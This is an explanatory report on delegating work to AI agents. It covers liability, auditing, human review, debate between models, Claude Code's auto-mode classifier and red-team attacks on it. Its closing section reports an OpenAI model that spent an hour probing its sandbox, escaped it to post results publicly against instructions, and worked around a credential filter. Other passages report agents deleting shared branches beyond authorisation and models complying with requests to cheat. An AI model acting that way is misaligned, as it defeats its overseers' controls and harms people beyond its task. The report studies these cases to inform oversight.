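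American hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. A bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack. As of early November it had not become law, and Dickinson Wright notes that there is no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Two lawsuits against OpenAI rely on existing law. A nonprofit filed one over intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and Florida's attorney general filed the other.

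Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Some scholars want to apply this rule to AI vendors, but Cheong and colleagues think it fits badly. Courts decide whether an act falls within that scope partly by considering whether the employee was serving personal ends, and an AI agent has none. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, or making the company that holds the evidence prove its case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines elements of both.

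In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let a job applicant's discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells screening software, was the employers' agent. But contracts can shift the cost back to the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't bind an outsider whose server an AI agent has damaged, because the outsider never agreed to it.

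Who pays for a harm also affects who prevents it. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, each of whom loses 500 a year to oversized orders, and a new safeguard would prevent these losses but cost the vendor 100,000 a year. If the vendor has to cover the total loss of 500,000, it will build the safeguard. If the customers bear their own losses, the vendor gains from building it only if enough of them would otherwise leave or are willing to pay more. Insurers may provide some of the missing incentive. Since 2025, Lloyd's of London has offered cover for businesses that face claims over underperforming AI products, and an insurer that covers such claims has reason to check how an agent performs.

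### Is this ordinary outsourcing?

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that much of the resistance to delegating to AI resembles a moral panic. He says managers have always handed work to people who know more than they do, and what matters is the task, the controls and who remains accountable. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson gained control of both his trades and the office that processed them. The inquiry blamed managers for failing to separate those duties, not delegation itself. Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 airliner that it struggled to see and fix problems, and the programme ran almost three years late. Spinellis concludes that a firm should keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge it and replace the supplier.

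The comparison holds well for the vendor, which wants money and customers as any supplier does. The owner can pay it by results, keep a second vendor in reserve and sue if the contract lets her. The comparison is weaker for the agent itself. A freelancer told to order 7,000 units instead of 70 would probably call to check. Spinellis lists among the differences that an AI agent often won't notice when a formally correct instruction is absurd, and that it can turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors. It may also have no dependable memory of past work, and its behaviour can change without notice. A conventional supplier's staff would catch some of these problems before the customer heard of them, so the owner now has to provide checks that used to come with the service.

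Spinellis therefore recommends AI agents for work that is bounded, observable and reversible, and that can be checked objectively. The weekly order qualifies if the supplier accepts cancellations and the owner later compares each order with what the line used. He advises against delegating important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess. That rules out many of the tasks where the knowledge gap is widest, unless the principal finds a way to check work she couldn't have done herself.

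## How can a principal check decisions they could not have made?

Checking a decision is often easier than making it. The owner couldn't have worked out this week's order herself, but on Friday she can count what is left on the shelf. She has at least four ways to check an agent that knows more than she does, though each requires something she may not have.

| Way of checking | What it needs |
|---|---|
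| Wait for the outcome | A result that would have looked different if the decision had been wrong |
| Audit a sample in depth | Cases whose right answer she knows or can pay to find out |
| Ask a second expert | Someone competent whose errors and interests differ from the agent's |
| Have another AI system criticise the work | A critic that is better than the judge, and a judge who tests the critic's claims |

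### When outcomes teach nothing

Suppose the agent also decides what to do with each faulty motor in the plant. It can have a new bearing fitted for $200 or buy a new motor for $2,000. If it buys a new motor when a bearing would have been enough, the line runs perfectly and the owner never finds out.

Economists call such services credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where an expert knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. A driver whose car runs again knows that the repair worked, but not whether a cheaper one would have. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) points out that consumers who rely on a language model for expert knowledge can't adequately judge its expertise either.

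Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three things that can go wrong. In undertreatment, the buyer gets too little and the fault comes back. In overtreatment, she gets more than she needs. In overcharging, she pays for work that the seller didn't do. If she sees only whether the fault is gone, she can detect undertreatment but not the other two.

Judging agents by outcomes alone can therefore favour the wrong one. Suppose 100 motors fail, and half of them need only a bearing. A careful agent that is right 90% of the time spends $110,000, and five of its motors fail again. An agent that replaces every motor spends $200,000 and has the better repair record, because none fail again. A developer who rewarded agents for repairs that last could train them to overspend in the same way.

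Liability can protect buyers by making the seller answer for a repair that fails. Verifiability can also help, because the buyer can confirm which repair the seller did, for example by asking the mechanic for the old part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that either is enough in theory, if customers are alike and splitting the diagnosis from the repair would be costly, because sellers then have reason to set prices that remove the temptation to cheat. When buyers can verify the work, for example, sellers earn the same profit on each kind of repair.

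The theory held up only partly in the laboratory. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) reports an experiment with 936 participants in which liability had a crucial effect on how well the market worked and verifiability only a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation also made little difference. This matters for AI agents because an activity log provides only verifiability. It can show that the agent bought a motor, but not that the old one was beyond repair.

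### Auditing a sample

Researchers have measured overtreatment by sending in customers whose needs they already knew. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews several such studies. In Switzerland, Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another study, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. About 45% of the taxi drivers in a third study took at least a short detour. In India, insurance agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time.

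The owner can do the same by sending the agent the readings from a motor that she knows needs only a bearing. As with disguised tests, the agent must not be able to tell this case from a real one. She can also audit real decisions afterwards by keeping the old motors and paying an engineer to dismantle a few. She should choose which ones at random, after the agent has decided, so that it can't take more care over the motors she will examine.

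Gottschalk and colleagues counted every recommendation as fraudulent, though some of the dentists may have made honest mistakes. An audit is useful either way, because a needless motor still costs the owner $1,800.

Small audits give only rough estimates. With 50 bad recommendations from 180 dentists, the true rate is plausibly between 22% and 35%. If the owner has 20 motors dismantled and finds five were repairable, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 47%. An audit of 20 motors is therefore enough to show a serious problem, but not whether last month's change to the instructions reduced it.

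### Asking a second expert

A second opinion is cheaper than a full investigation, but the second expert may have the same reason to mislead as the first. A mechanic who hopes to win the repair job has little reason to say that the car is fine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the usual remedy of separating advice from sales, as when doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacies sell them. The car owner should pay the second mechanic for an opinion and give the repair work to someone else.

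Having an expert on one's side seems to change what other experts recommend. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also be healthier, so overtreatment may not explain all of the difference.

The owner needs a second opinion only when the agent chooses a new motor. If it wrongly chooses a bearing, the motor will fail again and she will find out, but nothing will reveal that a new motor was unnecessary. At $100 each, second opinions are worth buying if they save her $1,800 more than once in every 18 cases.

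The second expert's errors must also differ from the agent's. Suppose each of them is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no decisions.

| How their errors are related | They agree in | Share of agreed decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% of cases | 1.2% |
| Half of each one's errors are shared | 90% of cases | 5.6% |
| Identical | 100% of cases | 10% |

Models that make the same mistakes agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is right. An owner who checks decisions with a second copy of the same model might be reassured when it agrees every time, but she has learned almost nothing. A model from another developer is a better choice, though it may make some of the same mistakes.

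### Does human review help?

A common safeguard is to have a person review the agent's proposal and make the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.23 is a loss of about 2 points.

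When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one of the experiments, people sorted bird photographs and detected fake hotel reviews with an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination was 90% accurate. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination was 69% accurate, 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. A principal who delegates because the agent knows more is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

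Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor that covers only generative AI and uses results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

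*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that reviewers could do better if they received explanations from the AI and learned afterwards whether they had been right. That could help someone who reviews the weekly order. It is less useful for credence goods, where nobody learns who was right unless the principal pays for an audit.

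### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A principal can let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and review the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with members of the public who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

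In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's estimate every time. Agarwal and colleagues measured how accurate people were at each level of the estimate and compared that with simply following the AI. People were more accurate than the AI when it put the probability between about a third and two-thirds, and less accurate outside that range. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, which they tested on a new group.

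| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People helped only on the cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them the estimate for those cases made no detectable difference, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases well between people and the AI.

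Reviewers did badly on the other cases mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

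Professionals can fail for a different reason, which is that they give the AI's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment with radiologists, found that this was part of why AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Having contextual information that the AI lacked did improve it. So a reviewer may be most useful when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the building is about to be sold.

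People can improve accuracy less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, did the same task with web access. Alone, it was 86.4% accurate. The best division of cases would raise accuracy to 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of them. If people decided every case after seeing the model's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The 86.7% and 83.0% figures assume that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked 20 of the remaining apparent mistakes and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

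These results don't show that a principal can trust an AI's stated confidence without checking it. The researchers used thousands of statements with known answers to adjust GPT-4o's raw estimates until 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. An owner who wants to let her agent replace motors whenever it is 90% sure first needs an audited sample that shows how often it is right at that level of confidence. The AI in the experiment also had no reason to mislead anyone. An agent with other aims could report high confidence in the decisions it didn't want people to see.

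### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

A reviewer who can't find the flaws in a decision may still recognise them once someone points them out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most people deciding whether to accept a model's answer are in the same position as the judge in consultancy. In earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues, many human judges went wrong because the consultant had obscured the evidence.

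*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had one true and one false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers recorded each person's answer before and after the debate or consultation.

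| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Panels of people, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

People did better with debate but not with a single adviser. Still, 58% is not much better than tossing a coin, and an owner could hardly rely on it to approve expensive purchases. The starting figures were low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. A debate also needs someone to argue the other side, whereas an agent in ordinary use presents only its own proposal.

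Among the weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse, though its decline could have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A principal who replaces human reviewers with a committee of cheap models may therefore gain little.

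*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when an AI judge does benefit from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic problems by itself and the judge 12.5%.

The critic helped in three of five pairings, raising the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer of the wrong solutions, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right ones about as often as before.

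In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had given its assessment. They summarised its objection as one more opinion when they should have tested it. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, a good judge works through the program with that input.

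Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gives most of the benefit with less work. Before relying on it, Elasky and colleagues propose testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The first test requires problems with known answers, so the principal still needs her audited sample.

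It is unclear whether such methods will keep up with better models. Elasky and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games and found that debate gave a weaker overseer the best chance for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

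### When may review stop?

All these checks cost money, so a principal must also decide how long to keep paying for them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to oversee as a separate question from how, and proves that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety under certain conditions. A simpler calculation, which uses invented figures and comes from no study, shows how much the owner can conclude from a clean record.

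Suppose a review costs $40, an error costs $5,000, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors in the cases they see. The average saving from a review is d × error rate × 5,000. Review is therefore worth its cost while

40 < d × error rate × 5,000

A reviewer who catches every error is worth paying if the agent errs in more than 0.8% of cases, but the threshold doubles to 1.6% if the reviewer catches only half.

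The owner can use a run of clean reviews to put an upper limit on the error rate. If reviewers catch a fraction d of errors, the share of cases in which they find an error is d × the error rate. If that share were 3/n or more, they would have at most about a 5% chance of finding nothing in n cases. So after n clean reviews, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/(d × n).

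At that limit, another review would save d × 3/(d × n) × 5,000. The share d cancels out, leaving 15,000/n, which falls below $40 once n passes 375. She can therefore stop after about 375 clean cases, however good or bad her reviewers are. The table shows what could still be going wrong at that point.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Error rate could still be as high as | Largest average loss per case without review | Part that review would prevent |
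|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% | $40 | $40 |
| 50% | 1.6% | $80 | $40 |
| 20% | 4% | $200 | $40 |

With weak reviewers, the owner stops paying for reviews because more would waste money, but the agent may still be costing her $200 a case. To find out whether it is, she needs a better check, such as an in-depth audit of a small sample. She can estimate d by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, but if they catch 10 out of 20, d could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

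If the reviewers find one error, she needs about 590 cases instead of 375, or about 790 if they find two. Extending the count also gives her another opportunity to stop too soon. If the true error rate is at break-even, one extension raises the chance of wrongly stopping from 5% to nearly 8%.

An agent that makes ten decisions a day produces 375 cases in less than eight working weeks, while collecting 375 weekly orders takes more than seven years. A hundred firms that pooled their reviews of the same ordering agent could collect that many in four weeks, but only if their cases were alike.

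The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the reviewed ones. If 5% of cases are of an unusual kind, such as orders from abroad, then 375 cases include only about 19 of that kind, and the agent could be getting one in six of those wrong.

Judging an agent by its error rate in a sample of reviewed cases assumes that all errors cost the same. Suppose one case in 1,000 leads to a $1 million disaster, an average loss of $1,000 a case. An owner who has 375 cases reviewed has a 69% chance of seeing no disasters, even if her reviewers catch every error. She should therefore keep reviewing any decision that could ruin her, even if the agent's record is clean, or stop letting the agent make it.

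The model must also stay the same, so the count starts again with each new version. And the agent must behave the same way when nobody is reviewing its work, which it may not do if it can work out that review ends after 375 cases. The owner can guard against both problems by continuing to review a few cases, picked at random after the agent has acted.

Reviewing one case in 20 costs only $2 per case, but it is slow to reveal a problem. Suppose an unannounced update raises the agent's error rate to 10%, and reviewers catch half of the errors they see. On average, they will find the first one after 400 cases, by which time the agent will have made 40 errors, costing $200,000. If they review every case, they will find the first one after about 20. The owner should return to full review whenever she learns of an update, and press the vendor to announce every one.

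Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn 1% of correct decisions, at $5,000 each, those errors cost about $50 a case, which is more than the review itself. The fact-checking estimates suggest that this can happen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, letting people decide every case would add 3.4 errors per 100, or $170 a case at $5,000 per error.

Once the owner knows when to stop reviewing, she still has to decide whether to use the agent at all. Suppose it saves her $120 a case compared with an employee, counting the cost of the employee's errors but not the agent's. If her reviewers catch half of all errors and find none in 375 cases, the agent's errors probably cost her no more than about $80 a case, so she can be fairly confident of coming out ahead. If they catch only a fifth, those errors could cost her as much as $200 a case, more than the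 agent saves. More reviews of the same quality still wouldn't be worth $40 each, but she might do better to give the work back to the employee until she finds someone who can check it properly.

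## How much latitude do AI agents get, and do their limits hold?

Few people who use AI agents are likely to wait for 375 clean reviews before they stop checking. The best public data on what they do instead come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Under the original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asks the user to approve every file it writes and every command it runs. Users can also turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent work without asking.

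Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

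Newcomers seem to check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Growing trust may not explain the whole difference. Cautious users may give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's habits changed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

### Does latitude lag behind ability?

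Most unattended work is short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. In autumn 2025, only one turn in a thousand ran longer than 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, before falling back somewhat. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that ability alone doesn't explain the rise, and that existing models could handle more latitude than they get. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

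Anthropic also cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The company concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and the other is the time the software ran. A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to safe latitude, because an owner whose agent failed at half its jobs would want to check all of them.

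The company sells the agent and stands to earn more when customers trust it with longer jobs, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also used the findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The measurements may still be accurate, but they show how much latitude users give the agent, not how much would be safe.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Agents therefore get less supervision on the work that is probably hardest to check. Delegation theory can justify more latitude where the principal knows less, but users may be supervising less because approving hundreds of steps is impractical. About 0.8% of the actions, or some 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Claude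 itself classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level of supervision may be lower.

Agents also stop on their own to let users decide. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. In the tests of incomplete instructions, by contrast, agents seldom asked about unclear constraints. Both findings could be right, because an agent can ask only about gaps it notices.

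In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Its researchers know far more about Claude than the owner of a small manufacturer does, so the latitude they give it doesn't show how much she should give her purchasing agent.

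### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic has published two figures for how often Claude Code's users approve its requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, a figure from around the launch of auto mode in March 2026, which Help Net Security covered in *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives 97%. The increase could reflect careless approval, safer requests or a different way of counting.

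A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. The more important measure is the share of harmful requests a reviewer stops, which Anthropic measured with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows the results.

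| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic found in a separate study that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so many of them probably pass 50 requests often.

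The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The company also wanted people to adopt the product it was testing. But even a reviewer who caught three times as many commands as the testers would have caught fewer than half as many as the classifier.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and they may use manual approval for work where more can go wrong, since Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes.

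Users are much more critical of Claude's plans, and reject 39% of them. One possible reason is that a user who doesn't understand a command can still see from a plan that the agent is about to build something she doesn't want. If so, users should focus on a few questions about their aims and leave the routine steps to an automatic check.

Many users had already stopped reviewing each step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The classifier adds a check that these users didn't have.

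In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can still choose another mode, but for those who never look at the setting, Anthropic has decided how much latitude the agent gets.

### Do people foresee what an agent will choose?

A principal has to predict what an agent will do with latitude before granting it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people do this. In January 2025, 300 Americans made a series of choices involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The AI's choices came from GPT-4o.

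| Choice | People's own average | GPT-4o's average | What people predicted for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 49 | 32 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 12 | 36 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 175 | 282 |

In every problem, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also assumed that the AI shared their tastes. Someone who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People who used AI more often didn't predict its choices any better.

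In experiments with human subordinates, principals often kept decisions they should have delegated. He et al. show how people could make the opposite mistake with AI. A principal who underestimates how much the agent's choices differ from her own delegates too much, and can even end up worse off when the agent improves.

In the weekly order example, suppose the owner perceives only half of her agent's lean and must either place the order herself or hand it over completely. Handing it over is better than ordering 50 units every week if the lean is below 28.9. When the agent's lean is 60, she perceives 30, so she orders 50 units herself and loses 833. If the developer then reduces the lean to 50, she perceives 25, so she hands over the order and her loss rises to 2,500.

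| Actual lean | Lean she perceives | Loss if she either decides alone or hands over fully | Loss if she sets the ceiling that suits the lean she perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 833 (decides alone) | 1,170 (ceiling of 70) |
| 50 | 25 | 2,500 (hands over) | 1,094 (ceiling of 75) |

With a ceiling, the improvement helps her. She would still do better to ignore both agents and order 50 units herself, but a ceiling limits the damage when she misjudges the agent, even if she doesn't realize she has.

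GPT-4o is an old model, and it knew nothing about the person it was choosing for, so newer agents may choose more as people expect. People's tendency to assume that an agent shares their tastes will probably last longer, because the same agent can't agree with two users who want different things. Participants also got no feedback, whereas an owner who sees an order every week can learn from it.

### Vague goals and explicit rules

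A principal can also use an agent's latitude to avoid asking openly for something dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people one cent per spot for reporting ten private die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine and instructed it in one of three ways.

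| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Picked example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write down that a one should be reported as a six, whereas with the dial she can ask for more profit without specifying any false report. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same results. The figure for the dial may overstate dishonesty, since the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Participants could also expect to gain only about 25 cents at most by cheating.

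When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask for more of it from machines than from human agents. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat fully, even though they were paid to follow instructions. But Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%.

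Warnings reduced the models' compliance, but their wording mattered. Köbis and colleagues compared a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, especially when it came at the end of the user's message. This approach is hard to use widely because somebody has to foresee and ban each kind of misconduct. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

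In these cases the agent does what its principal wants, and the harm falls on somebody else. The owner's bank, for example, might care a great deal whether she told her agent to "make the stock figures look healthy" or gave it a rule for valuing each item. A written rule limits the agent and also commits the principal to something others can check.

### How developers write limits down

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and both documents discuss how much latitude models should have on long tasks. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an agreed scope for such work. The scope should specify which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or disclosing data, and when the agent must stop for approval. It should also expire, so the work ends unless somebody renews the authority.

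Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model not to take high-stakes actions that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, but take special care before doing anything destructive. If it can't complete a task within the stated limits, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard.

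An agreed scope covers only what the parties thought of when they agreed it. Asking what the principal would forbid also covers situations they didn't foresee, but it requires the agent to know what she wants, which is often what it knows least about. For example, an agent that hasn't heard about the sale of the building has no reason to think the owner would forbid an order for 70 units.

Anthropic's records contain many errors of this kind. In one example, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In another, a user asked it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. It started deleting them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their machine. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager", because the agent is trying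 to help but goes further than the user would approve. The company says it doesn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

### Turning limits into software

Auto mode applies limits like these before the agent acts. Some actions need no check, including reading files and editing those inside the project, where the user can review and reverse the changes. The classifier checks everything else, such as running commands or contacting outside services. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

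The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier also treats anything the agent has chosen for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Removing the explanations solves part of the problem with consulting a strategic agent, since the check doesn't depend on the agent's claims. It also excludes honest explanations that might have justified an unusual step.

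Among 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

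Even when false alarms are rare, they can outnumber real ones. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier stops about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. If every block went to the user, she would soon learn to approve them without checking. Sending most blocks back to the agent saves her attention for the few that reach her.

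Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems for safety, found more weaknesses in the classifier by building artificial attacks against it. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo kept secret until the end, so it hadn't just learned the ones Anthropic had seen.

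In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while they worked. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

The classifier checks whether an action is authorised and safe, but not whether it is wise. It might stop a purchasing agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger, but it wouldn't catch the agent ordering ten units too many every week.

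### An agent that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had broken out of its limits. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's rules asked entrants to post theirs on a public website, and the model followed those rules instead.

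The model was working in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have prevented this. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its results. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the same barrier. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

In another case, an automatic filter blocked the model from using a credential, and the model worked around the filter while telling the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a check on single actions missed their combined effect. Ceilings on single projects left a similar gap at India's state-owned firms.

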